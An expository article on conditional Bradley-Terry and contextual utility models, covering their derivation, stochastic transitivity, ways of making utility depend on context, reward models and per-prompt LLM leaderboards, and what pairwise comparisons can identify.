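# Conditional Bradley-Terry and contextual utility models of preference

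## Choices between pairs, utilities and contexts

A conditional Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of how people choose between two options. It assigns each option a number, its utility, that depends on the circumstances of the judgment, and converts the difference between the two utilities into the probability that one option beats the other. Statisticians have used the much older plain Bradley-Terry model, which leaves out the circumstances, to rate chess players, rank scientific journals and compare wines. More recently, developers of large language models have adopted the conditional version. They collect human judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better, fit a utility to those judgments, and train the language model towards responses with a high utility. The fitted utility is called a reward model.

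Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a list, and that a pairwise choice can separate two options that would get the same rating on a like/dislike scale. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, observe that a person offered the same options does not always choose the same one, even when the circumstances seem alike in every relevant respect. A fixed ranking of A above B cannot explain this variation, so the models give the probability of each choice instead.

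### The formula and where it comes from

In its oldest form the Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

An option three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Most modern work uses the logarithm of the strength, u(A) = log a, and calls that the utility. The same formula then reads

P(A beats B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

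Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance of choosing the option with higher utility is 73.1% when the gap is 1, 88.1% when it is 2 and 95.3% when it is 3.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice from sets of any size, so some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

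Of the many ways to derive the formula, the random utility derivation matters most for what follows. It builds on a 1927 idea of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each option makes an impression on the person choosing, equal to the option's utility plus a random error, and the person takes the option that made the stronger impression. The derivation assumes that the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the chance of a draw below t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ). The formula then follows in three steps.

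1. The impression of B falls below t with probability exp(−b e⁻ᵗ), where b = e^u(B) is B's strength.
2. The impression of A has density a e⁻ᵗ exp(−a e⁻ᵗ) at t.
3. A wins if B's impression falls below A's, wherever A's happens to be. Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over all t gives

P(A beats B) = ∫ a e⁻ᵗ exp(−(a + b) e⁻ᵗ) dt = a / (a + b).

The last equality holds because the integrand is a/(a + b) times the density of a Gumbel impression with strength a + b, and a density integrates to one. Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ.

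Hamilton and colleagues recount a psychological reason for using the Gumbel distribution, which Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967. Suppose an impression results from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the impression is close to normally distributed, which gives Thurstone's model, with the normal curve in place of the logistic one. If the mind registers only the largest stimulus, extreme value theory leads to the Gumbel for most familiar stimulus distributions. This account is appealing but is hardly evidence about how minds work. The two models usually fit almost identically, so choice data can seldom show which explanation is right. The logistic version has simpler algebra.

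The derivation also does not specify whose error it is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the randomness to drawing annotators, the people who supply the judgments, from a population. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, with a fixed personal deviation from the true utility of each response. A figure of 73.1% may therefore describe one person who chooses A 73.1% of the time, as Davidson and Marschak had in mind, or a population in which 73.1% of people firmly prefer A. If each person judges a pair once, the two situations produce the same data.

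Sun and colleagues also explain how the error differences between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C can all be logistic, even though the sum of two independent logistic variables is not. The differences are not independent, because the error on B enters two of them. Giving each response one Gumbel error, all with the same spread, allows all three differences to be logistic at once.

That spread, called the noise scale, has been 1 so far. With a spread of s, the formula becomes σ((u(A) − u(B))/s), and s is usually absorbed into the utilities.

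### Log-odds that add up, and grades of transitivity

The odds of A over B are P(A beats B) divided by P(B beats A). Under the Bradley-Terry model they equal a/b, so their logarithm is exactly the utility difference u(A) − u(B). For three options the middle utility cancels:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Suppose A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time. Each log-odds is 1, and they add up to 2, so under the Bradley-Terry model A must beat C 88.1% of the time.

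The converse also holds, as I. J. Good showed in 1955. If choice probabilities have log-odds that add up in this way, and none of them is 0 or 1, they follow the Bradley-Terry model. We can pick one option as a reference and define each option's utility as its log-odds against that reference. Additivity then guarantees that the log-odds between any two options are the difference of their utilities, as the model requires.

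The Bradley–Terry model is restrictive. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only n − 1 free utilities. For ten options, 9 utilities determine all 45 probabilities.

Weaker conditions exist, and they come in grades. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and that B beats C at least half the time. Cattelan distinguishes three requirements on the remaining pair:

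- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as in the closer of the other two contests.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of two nonnegative gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Thurstone's model also satisfies it. The Bradley-Terry model is more restrictive than this condition because its log-odds add. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 69.2% of the time, while strong stochastic transitivity allows any figure of at least 60%.

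Rock-paper-scissors violates even the weak condition, because each move beats one of the others and loses to the third. No assignment of utilities to the three moves can reproduce this cycle. The cycle is in the choice probabilities, and a single circular set of choices is much weaker evidence of one than it looks. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each of the three pairs is judged once, independently. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 6.4%. The chance of the opposite circle is the same, because log-odds are additive. About one such set of judgments in eight is therefore circular, even though the utilities put the three options in a consistent order.

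### Putting the context into the utility

A medical question might have three answers. Answer A is short and technical, B is long and plain, and C advises seeking care at once. Which answer has the highest utility depends on the reader and the situation. A clinician may want A, a lay adult with an evening to read may want B, and C is best for somebody in an emergency.

The conditional Bradley-Terry model therefore attaches the utility to a response and a context together:

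P(y1 beats y2 given x) = σ(u(x, y1) − u(x, y2)).

The two responses are y1 and y2, and the context x is everything else the judgment is conditioned on, including the prompt, the user's goal or state, and a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). The quantity in brackets is the utility difference, Δ. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same formula for reward models, but replaces u with a neural network's score for a completion given the prompt.

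The table sets out utilities for the medical example, with one choice probability worked out from each row. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Context | A: short, technical | B: long, plain | C: seek care at once | One choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 2 | 1 | 0 | A beats B: σ(2 − 1) = 73.1% |
| Lay adult with time | 0 | 2 | 1 | B beats A: σ(2 − 0) = 88.1% |
| Emergency | 1 | 0 | 2 | C beats A: σ(2 − 1) = 73.1% |

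Everything from the plain model still holds within each row. The log-odds add up and strong stochastic transitivity is satisfied, so no row contains a cycle, although an equal mixture of the three rows does. The formula imposes no constraints between rows. The clinician mostly prefers A to B and the lay adult mostly prefers B to A, and the model treats both as correct reports of different utilities. Utilities also can't be compared between rows. The 2 for A in the clinician's row and the 2 for C in the emergency row do not represent equal satisfaction, because adding the same amount to a whole row leaves every choice probability in it unchanged.

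Statisticians were making preference models depend on circumstances decades before anyone trained a reward model. In 1973 Springall proposed writing an option's utility as a weighted sum of its measured features, such as the roughness of a sound or the sweetness of a drink. In 1998 Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser showed how to include traits of the person who judges. Their data come from 303 students in Vienna who chose between pairs of six foreign universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students chose London and 91 chose Paris. Cattelan reanalyses the data with a Thurstone model that allows for "no preference". In the fitted model, a student with good English and French whose main subject is management chooses London with probability 0.46 and Paris with probability 0.41. For a student with the same language skills but a different main subject, the probabilities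 are 0.55 and 0.33.

That model includes a student's language and subject because they raise the utility of some universities relative to others. A separate term for the student's age would change all six utilities by the same amount and cancel out of every comparison. A circumstance can affect a choice only to the extent that its effect on utility differs between the options.

### Four things that people call context

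The word "context" covers at least four different things in writing on choice, and they enter the model in different places.

In the formula above, x stands for recorded circumstances, such as the languages field in the Vienna questionnaire or the prompt in a file of comparisons between chatbot responses. The utility can include anything recorded in the data.

Other circumstances affect the judgment but are not recorded in the data, and these are called hidden context. If the data include the medical question and the three answers but not who asked, nobody can tell which judgments concern the clinician, the lay adult or the emergency. The usual statistical description is a mixture, in which the observed probability is a weighted average of several Bradley-Terry probabilities, one for each hidden situation. Fang and colleagues call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", and the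 average need not fit any Bradley-Terry model. Whether a circumstance is recorded or hidden depends on the design of the data collection form. Adding the question "Are you a health professional?" would record a good part of the hidden context in the medical example.

Economists and psychologists often use "context" differently, to mean the set of alternatives on offer. Luce's axiom holds that the relative chance of picking one option over another stays the same whatever else is available, so an option's chance of being picked is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The standard objection is the red bus and blue bus example, in which a traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus the other half, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. The axiom implies that the car falls to a third of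 the trips, because the car must remain as likely as the blue bus, and the blue bus is as likely as the red one. Any sensible forecast would leave the car at a half and split the rest between the buses. When two responses are compared, the set on offer is just the pair, and the corresponding restriction in the conditional model is that u(x, y1) does not change with y2. That could fail in the medical example if, for example, answer B seemed long-winded only when it was shown beside answer A.

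Finally there is the manner of presentation, for instance which of two answers appears first on the screen. People may lean towards the first whatever it contains. Fang and colleagues class this positional bias with home advantage in sport, since both attach to one side of one particular comparison. That is why position, unlike age in the student example, does not cancel. The simplest treatment adds a constant h in favour of the option shown first:

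P(y1 beats y2 given x, y1 shown first) = σ(u(x, y1) − u(x, y2) + h).

With a position effect of h = 0.5, two equally good answers split 62.2% to 37.8%. Formally, h is like any other term in the model, but the analyst estimates it to keep it out of the utility. The fact that answer A was on the left is no reason to prefer it, whereas the fact that the asker is a clinician can be.

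## Ways of making utility depend on context

The conditional formula does not connect the rows of a utility table, so anyone who fits the model has to decide how much the rows have in common. The options range from a separate table for each context to a single function that gives the utility of any response in any context.

The fitting rule is the same throughout. Suppose that in comparison k, in context x_k, response w_k beat response l_k. The log-likelihood of the data is

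ℓ(u) = Σ_k log σ(u(x_k, w_k) − u(x_k, l_k)),

and the usual estimate is the u that maximises it. If a candidate u gives a response an 88.1% chance of winning, a win adds −0.13 to the sum and a loss adds −2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. The forms below differ only in the functions u that the analyst allows.

### A separate table for each context

Suppose there are G contexts and a fixed list of n items, where an item may be a response or a system that writes responses. The freest form has one number for each item in each context:

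u(g, i) = u_gi.

The log-likelihood then splits into G separate sums, one per context, and the analyst fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to each context's data. One number in each row can be set to zero, which leaves G(n − 1) free parameters. The medical example, with three contexts and three answers, has six.

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of language models on marketing tasks, uses this form. Participants chose the better of two responses to the same brand brief. The analysis fits one pooled model to all the votes and a separate model to each of three prompt types, called Insights, Ideas and Wild Ideas. In the pooled fit, scores range only from −0.27 to 0.18, so the top language model should beat the bottom one about 61% of the time.

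The data can also determine the groups. The software described in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) splits rankings by covariates (measured circumstances) and fits a separate model in each subgroup. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) clusters queries and evaluates a cluster's scores by how well they predict the votes on each query.

Separate tables cannot score a context without a table or an item without an entry. Splitting the data by context also quickly leaves too little to fit each table. In *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020), the context is the date of a match, and a date may have only one match. A separate fit for such a date has no finite solution, because the likelihood keeps rising as the winner's utility goes to infinity.

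Prompts raise the same difficulty. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate how many votes a separate ranking for questions about SQL, a database language, would require. Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. SQL questions make up 0.6% of what visitors submit, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such questions. Frick and colleagues estimate that this would require around a million votes in total, which would take months to collect, although the 0.6% share implies 500,000 to 830,000. A ranking for one kind of SQL question, such as joining tables, would require an even larger total, and a ranking for a single prompt would be infeasible.

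### A fixed list of items with coefficients that vary

A less extravagant form keeps the list of items and makes each item's utility a function of the context:

u(x, i) = θ_i(x).

Statisticians call this a varying-coefficient model, a class that Hastie and Tibshirani proposed in 1993. If d numbers describe the context, the simplest version is linear:

θ_i(x) = β_0i + β_i · x.

Each item has an intercept and d slopes. That makes n(d + 1) parameters, of which (n − 1)(d + 1) are free.

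In the medical example, two yes/no features can describe the context: whether the asker is a health professional and whether the matter is urgent. The lay adult with time has neither feature, so that row gives the intercepts for A, B and C, which are 0, 2 and 1. Being a professional adds 2, −1 and −1, and urgency adds 1, −2 and 1, which reproduces the clinician's row and the emergency row. The model can now score a clinician in an emergency, a context from which no judgments exist. The utilities are 3, −1 and 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time. That prediction depends entirely on the assumption that the two effects add, which could be wrong here because a clinician with a collapsing patient might well prefer C.

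The assumption saves more parameters as the number of features grows. Ten yes/no features define 1,024 contexts. For ten items, a separate utility table for each context would require 9,216 free parameters in total, while the linear form needs 99.

The slopes in a fitted model may have little effect. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) applies the linear form to recommendation algorithms, using a dataset's characteristics as the context, to predict which algorithms will do best on a new dataset. It warns that the fitted model tends to reduce to the overall ranking, with the covariates having little or no effect.

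The functions θ_i need not be linear. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* assumes only that utilities change smoothly with time, and smooths the match results over neighbouring dates before fitting the model. This is a simple case of pooling, which means using comparisons from other contexts to estimate the utility in a given context.

Much of the statistical work on covariates in ranking shares more than this. Every item keeps one fixed utility, and the covariates have the same coefficients for all items:

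u(x, i) = u_i + v · z_i,

where z_i describes item i's circumstances in this particular comparison. With p covariates there are n − 1 + p free parameters. The model generalises home advantage in sport, where z_i is 1 for the team at home and 0 for the visitors. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, studies it for large numbers of competitors who seldom meet, and *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) extends it to rankings of more than two items.

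A covariate that is the same for both items cancels out of the difference in their utilities, as the students' age does in the Vienna example. Prompt length also cancels, because both language models answer the same prompt, whereas a tennis player's age remains because it differs from the opponent's. To capture the effect of prompt length, a preference model needs item-specific slopes or features that combine the prompt with the response.

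Two papers relax other restrictions. In *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026) replace v · z_i with a neural network f(z_i), the same for all items. In their illustration, age helps a player up to 25 and hurts afterwards, which a single linear coefficient cannot express. In *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) allow more covariates than comparisons and apply their method to Hong Kong horse racing. They assume that only a few covariates have any effect, and penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. If at most k covariates matter, the data must be able to separate any 2k of them from one another and from the items' own utilities. The number is 2k because two rival explanations with k covariates each can involve up to 2k different covariates.

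### One function of context and response

None of these models can score an item that was not on the list. For that, the utility has to depend on what the response is like instead of which response it is:

u(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of m features of the context and response together, and w contains one weight for each feature. The model has m parameters, however many contexts and responses there are. One feature might be 1 when the asker is a health professional and the answer is technical, and 0 otherwise. Another might be 1 when the matter is urgent and the answer is short, and 0 otherwise. Given weights for such features, the model can score a fourth medical answer, D, which is short and plain, before anyone has compared it with another answer.

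Features of the context alone cancel here too. Features of the response alone do not cancel, but they shift its utility by the same amount in every context. All context dependence must therefore come from the joint features, and the model cannot represent a context-dependent effect that no joint feature captures.

The earlier linear forms are special cases. φ gives separate tables when it has one indicator for every pair of context and item, and the linear varying-coefficient model when its features are the products of every item indicator with every context feature. Each form is a logistic regression on the difference φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2), so the log-likelihood is concave and any local maximum is global.

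In a neural reward model, a network r(x, y) replaces w · φ(x, y) and learns its own features. The parameters are the network's weights, and concavity is lost. Fang and colleagues point out that this is the model of Luo and colleagues with every item's own utility set to zero, and that sharing one function allows predictions for prompts and responses absent from the data. However, a network returns a score for any input, so its ability to score a new response is not evidence that the score is right.

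| Form | Utility | Free parameters | Scores a new context? | Scores a new response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tables | u_gi | G(n − 1) | No | No |
| Varying coefficients, linear | β_0i + β_i · x | (n − 1)(d + 1) | Yes | No |
| Item utility plus shared effect | u_i + v · z_i | n − 1 + p | Yes | No |
| Joint features, linear | w · φ(x, y) | at most m | Yes | Yes |
| Neural reward model | r(x, y) | the network's weights | Yes | Yes |

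### A leaderboard for every prompt

Frick and colleagues build a varying-coefficient model in which the context is the full text of a prompt and the items are language models. They take a pretrained language model and replace its next-word prediction layer with a linear layer that has one output for each model they want to rate. Given a prompt x, the network returns coefficients θ_1(x) to θ_n(x), which serve as a leaderboard for that prompt. They train the network by maximising the usual likelihood in one pass through up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 130 models. The networks range from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

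Each coefficient in Prompt-to-Leaderboard belongs to a rated model and predicts how well that model will answer a prompt before it generates an answer. A reward model instead scores an existing answer, regardless of which model wrote it. Because Prompt-to-Leaderboard's coefficients don't depend on the answer, they can't distinguish a model's good answers from its bad ones. Adding a 131st model would also require a new output and votes to train it.

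To test the predictions, Frick and colleagues set aside 41,507 comparisons among 34 well-used models and measured the average negative log-likelihood of the votes. One baseline was uniform guessing, which gives every outcome the same probability. The other was the marginal leaderboard, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one coefficient per model for all prompts, which is the special case where θ_i(x) is constant. The best prompt-dependent network's improvement over the marginal leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over guessing. Evidently, knowing which two models are competing does little to help predict a single vote unless the prompt is also known. Predictions improved with more votes and with larger networks.

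The test prompts came from the same website as the training prompts, and the 34 models had plenty of votes. For a harder test, Frick and colleagues used LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively checkable answers. For each question, the 7-billion-parameter network picked one model from a smaller pool, and that model's answer counted. The choices scored 59.3, against 59.2 for the best single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is practically a tie, although the network did learn to pick sensibly from votes on other prompts alone.

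The live trial was more favourable. In January 2025 Frick and colleagues entered four routers, systems that pass each prompt to one of several models, on Chatbot Arena. Each router chose whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted coefficient for the prompt. The routers' networks had also learned from ties and from "both bad" votes, which can anchor the coefficients to an absolute standard. Over 8,616 votes, all four routers outscored the best single model, Google's Gemini-exp-1206. The top router scored 1389 points to Gemini's 1364, and on Chatbot Arena's Elo-type scale a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of direct contests. When each was scored on its own worst category of prompt, the lead was 51 points, or about 57%.

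The router that scored 1389 used a network with 1.5 billion parameters, yet it beat the routers with 3 and 7 billion. Frick and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in the score. If so, 1389 is the highest of four noisy results and probably overstates the gain somewhat. The finding that all four routers beat every individual model is more reliable. The routing pattern also makes sense, with mathematical prompts going heavily to OpenAI's o1 and creative ones to Gemini.

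When models differ in price, the router can maximise its expected win rate under a cap on average cost. Frick and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds for every prompt, this policy also maximises the router's leaderboard score, because a competitor's score rises strictly with its win rate against a fixed mix of opponents. If preferences for a prompt are not transitive, the policy that maximises win rate may not maximise the score.

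### One leaderboard from many

A company choosing a model for its staff needs to rank the models across all the prompts its staff write. Averaging the conditional win probabilities over those prompts gives correct overall win rates, but the averages need not follow any Bradley-Terry model, as with hidden context. The logistic curve σ flattens towards its ends, so the average of σ at several utility differences is generally not σ of the average difference.

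Suppose half the prompts are hard, with utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for models A, B and C, and half are so easy that all three models have utility 0. A beats B 88.1% of the time on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones, or 69.0% overall. B beats C equally often. If the overall rates followed a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds would add and A would beat C 83.3% of the time. In fact, A beats C 98.2% of the time on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones, or 74.1% overall. The overall rates therefore don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, even though the preferences contain no cycles and no prompts reverse the order of any two models.

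Frick and colleagues therefore fit a second Bradley-Terry model to the output of the first. In principle, they draw prompts from the chosen collection and pairs of models, simulate votes from the conditional probabilities, and fit one coefficient per model to those votes. They can skip the simulation because the log-likelihood is linear in each vote's outcome, so replacing the outcome with the probability of a win gives the expected log-likelihood. If the conditional model is correct, then with unlimited simulated data the procedure recovers the coefficients that ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting would give on unlimited real votes for those prompts.

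In the example, with the three pairs equally common, the refitted utilities are about 0.63, 0 and −0.63. They imply that A beats B 65.2% of the time and C 77.9% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their sum matches the true total for A. The refit preserves each model's average win rate and spreads the error over the pairs.

Frick and colleagues also consider averaging the coefficients over prompts, which would be easier. The difference between two models' average coefficients is the expected log-odds of a win, which can be positive for a model that loses most votes. If model A leads B by 10 on a tenth of prompts and trails by 1 on the rest, A's average coefficient is higher by 0.1. But A wins only 34% of the votes, because a lead of 10 wins hardly more often than a lead of 5.

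Researchers disagree about which summary an overall ranking should report. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, take the average coefficient as the standard target and offer the average win rate (the Borda score) as one of several alternatives. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed distribution of prompts, with equal weight on every pair of models. In the last example, the same conditional probabilities put A first under the average coefficient and B first under the other two summaries, so a leaderboard has to specify its summary as well as its prompts.

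The refit also lets a trained network rank models for a whole category of prompts without new votes. Frick and colleagues tested this on Chinese-language and mathematical prompts. They compared the win probabilities from the refitted leaderboard with those from a Bradley-Terry model fitted directly to held-out votes in the category. With 100 to 250 prompts, the difference was nearly as small as sampling error alone would produce. A direct fit needs thousands of votes, but the network had already been trained on up to 1.5 million, including votes on these kinds of prompts. For a category unlike anything on Chatbot Arena, 250 prompts might give a stable but wrong ranking.

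### How certain a ranking for one prompt can be

A leaderboard for a single prompt ranks the models even when the data barely separate them. To measure that uncertainty, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, replace the neural network with the linear form θ_i(x) = β_0i + β_i · x. Since only utility differences matter, they fix the overall level by requiring the intercepts, and the slopes for each feature, to sum to zero over the models.

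Confidence intervals for individual utilities are a poor guide to ranks, because ranks depend on differences between utilities and a tiny change in one utility can swap two models. Avelar Menendez and colleagues use a four-step procedure.

1. They fit the model and estimate, by resampling, how the errors in its coefficients vary together.
2. For a given prompt they compute the utility difference between each pair of models, with its standard error.
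3. They widen the intervals until, with 95% probability, all the intervals they need contain the true differences at once.
4. They treat a pair as ordered only if its interval excludes zero, and count. If two of ten models are reliably above a given model and five are reliably below it, its rank lies between 3 and 5.

For the rank of a single model, step 3 requires only the pairs that involve that model, but a whole ranking requires every pair and has wider intervals.

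They first applied the method to about 55,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, ranking five models with prompt length as the only feature. Length was measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For prompts below 14 tokens, the later of two GPT-4 versions was certainly first and the small open model Vicuna-7b certainly last. From 14 to 88 tokens, the earlier GPT-4 version was also certainly second. The ranking became less certain for longer prompts, and beyond 1,127 tokens every model could hold any rank from 1 to 5.

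The five models may still differ in how well they handle long prompts. The fit uses a straight line for the effect of length from ten tokens to two thousand, so the error in utility caused by a wrong slope grows with distance. For very long prompts, the slopes alone determine the models' order, but the data could not distinguish the slopes of any two models.

A second study uses about 140,000 comparisons, ten models and ten yes/no tags such as Code, Math and Creativity. When Specificity is the only tag, xAI's Grok-4 ranks first and its interval contains no other rank. Most intervals are much wider. Alibaba's Qwen-Max has the highest estimate for mathematical prompts, but its interval runs from rank 1 to 7. Each of the 100 intervals in the tables has its own 95% guarantee, so around five could miss the true rank even if the statistical model is correct.

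Combinations of tags produce sharper contrasts. For complex coding prompts, which carry six tags, Qwen-Max ranks second, with an interval from 1 to 3, and Grok-4 is certainly last. For creative prompts, Grok-4 is certainly first and Qwen-Max ninth. Yet Grok-4 is not last under any of the six coding tags alone. It ranks fifth for Code and first for Domain Knowledge. Its last place comes from adding six separate effects to one intercept, the same assumption that produced the prediction for a clinician in an emergency. The intervals measure sampling error but don't account for possible interactions between tags. They may also be too narrow because Avelar Menendez and colleagues split multi-turn conversations into independent comparisons, although judgments within one conversation are likely to be related.

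More flexible models avoid the additivity assumption but lose the confidence intervals. Frauen and colleagues explain that when a neural network supplies the conditional probabilities and the analyst averages its output over prompts, the network's errors pass into the average, and the standard formulas for confidence intervals do not account for them. They add a correction term to the average, which makes the intervals valid for large samples under broad conditions, whatever machine-learning method made the predictions. The method requires that every pair of models has some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt and that, given the prompt, the choice of which pairs to judge does not depend on what the votes would have been. The intervals apply to scores averaged over a population of prompts, not to the leaderboard for a single prompt.

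## What comparisons reveal about a context-dependent utility

A fitted model assigns a number to every response in every context, but each judgment it is fitted to compares only two responses. The numbers therefore depend partly on the judgments and partly on the analyst's conventions or the structure of the model. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the choice probabilities determine it. More judgments of the same kind make the estimate of an identified quantity more precise, but they cannot determine an unidentified one.

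### The level of utility in a context cancels

Take a conditional Bradley-Terry model with utility u and add an amount c(x), called a context offset, to the utility of every response in context x. The offset can differ from context to context in any way. The new choice probability is

σ([u(x, y1) + c(x)] − [u(x, y2) + c(x)]) = σ(u(x, y1) − u(x, y2)),

which is the old one. No comparison within a context can therefore distinguish the two utilities.

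The converse is also true. Suppose that u and u′ give the same probability for every pair in every context. Because σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities imply equal utility differences. Pick a reference response y0 in each context. Then

u′(x, y) = u(x, y) + [u′(x, y0) − u(x, y0)],

and the bracket does not depend on y, so it is a context offset. If the noise scale is fixed at 1, the offsets are all that complete knowledge of the choice probabilities would leave open. That is still one unknown number for every context.

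This also limits what anyone can learn about the effect of context. Suppose the utility is a sum of two parts, u(x, y) = a(x) + b(y). The first part cancels, as the students' age did in the Vienna example, and the choices are exactly those of a plain Bradley-Terry model with utility b(y). Context leaves a trace only when it changes the gap between two responses, which statisticians call an interaction. The quantity

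[u(x, y1) − u(x, y2)] − [u(x′, y1) − u(x′, y2)]

measures it, and is zero for all contexts and responses exactly when the utility has the form a(x) + b(y). In the medical example, answer A leads B by 1 for the clinician and trails by 2 for the lay adult, so the interaction is 3. The clinician's odds of choosing A over B are e³, or about 20, times the lay adult's. After subtracting each row's average from that table, every answer's utilities sum to zero over the three contexts. No answer is better overall, and all the preferences in the table come from interaction.

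The same ambiguity affects how we interpret coefficients. In the linear leaderboard of Avelar Menendez and colleagues, adding the same intercept and slopes to every language model produces an offset that is linear in the prompt's features. Their sum-to-zero rule excludes this offset, so a slope describes only how one model changes relative to the average model in the study. If longer prompts made all the models' answers worse by the same amount, every slope on length would be zero.

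### Utility differences are relative to the noise

If judgments are more random in some contexts than in others, the noise scale depends on the context and the formula becomes

P(y1 beats y2 given x) = σ((u(x, y1) − u(x, y2)) / s(x)).

Doubling both the utilities and the noise scale in a context leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A utility gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2 and a gap of 1 with a scale of 1 both give a 73.1% chance of choosing the higher-utility answer. Clinicians who care a lot about having answer A but judge in a hurry would produce the same expected vote shares as clinicians who care half as much and judge carefully enough to halve the noise.

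If the noise scale s(x) is the same in every context, setting it to 1 only chooses a unit of measurement. But if it varies, a model that sets it to 1 everywhere estimates u(x, y)/s(x), apart from the offset, so a context with careless judges looks like one where the responses differ little in utility.

Economists encountered this problem in logit models of travel and shopping, which extend the Bradley-Terry formula to choices among several options. The estimated weight on a price or a travel time is the true weight divided by the spread of everything the analyst did not observe. The spread cancels in the ratio of two weights from the same data, so economists can estimate how much people would pay to save an hour. Weights from two groups are not comparable, because the spread may differ between them. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a check for groups that may share the same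 tastes but differ in noise. If they do, plotting one group's weights against the other's gives a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the ratio of the noise scales. However, a group that cares half as much about everything would produce the same line, so this reading of the slope assumes that both groups care equally.

Some reward models go further and estimate a separate spread for every response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version in which the impression of a response is normally distributed with mean r(x, y) and standard deviation s(x, y). Then

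P(y1 beats y2 given x) = Φ((r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) / √(s(x, y1)² + s(x, y2)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. They prove that adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by a positive constant, leaves every probability unchanged. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the same algebra allows a different constant and a different multiplier for each prompt.

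Response times may help with the scale, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to assign larger utility differences to faster decisions. Ranking the differences could show that a gap in one context is larger than a gap in another, though it cannot reveal an offset, which cancels from each difference. But response times also depend on the annotator's speed and the text's complexity, so Kaufmann and colleagues only compare times within groups of similar comparisons. If each group contains a single context, this removes both the effect of a difficult text and any information about the relative scale of two contexts. In simulations, their method matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. The simulated response times depended on the true utility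 differences, so the saving with real annotators will depend on how closely their response times follow the strength of their preferences.

### When the comparisons are sufficient

Choice probabilities identify utility differences only if people have compared the right pairs. When each context has a separate table of utilities, the comparisons in that context form a graph whose points are responses and whose lines join the pairs people compared. The table is identified, up to its offset, if and only if this graph is connected. In a connected graph, the log-odds along a path between any two responses add up to their utility difference. In a disconnected graph, adding a constant to every utility in one connected piece changes none of the observed probabilities.

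Comparing A with B and B with C is therefore enough for the three medical answers. Finite data must satisfy a stricter condition, because a response that has won all its comparisons has an infinite estimated utility. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist if some response in each group has beaten one in the other, however the responses are split into two groups.

Preference data for reward models fall far short of this. Sun and colleagues note that developers often have N/2 comparisons for N responses, with each response appearing only once. The comparison graph then consists of disconnected edges, each joining two responses. If each prompt has its own table of utilities, its comparison reveals only the difference in utility between its two responses.

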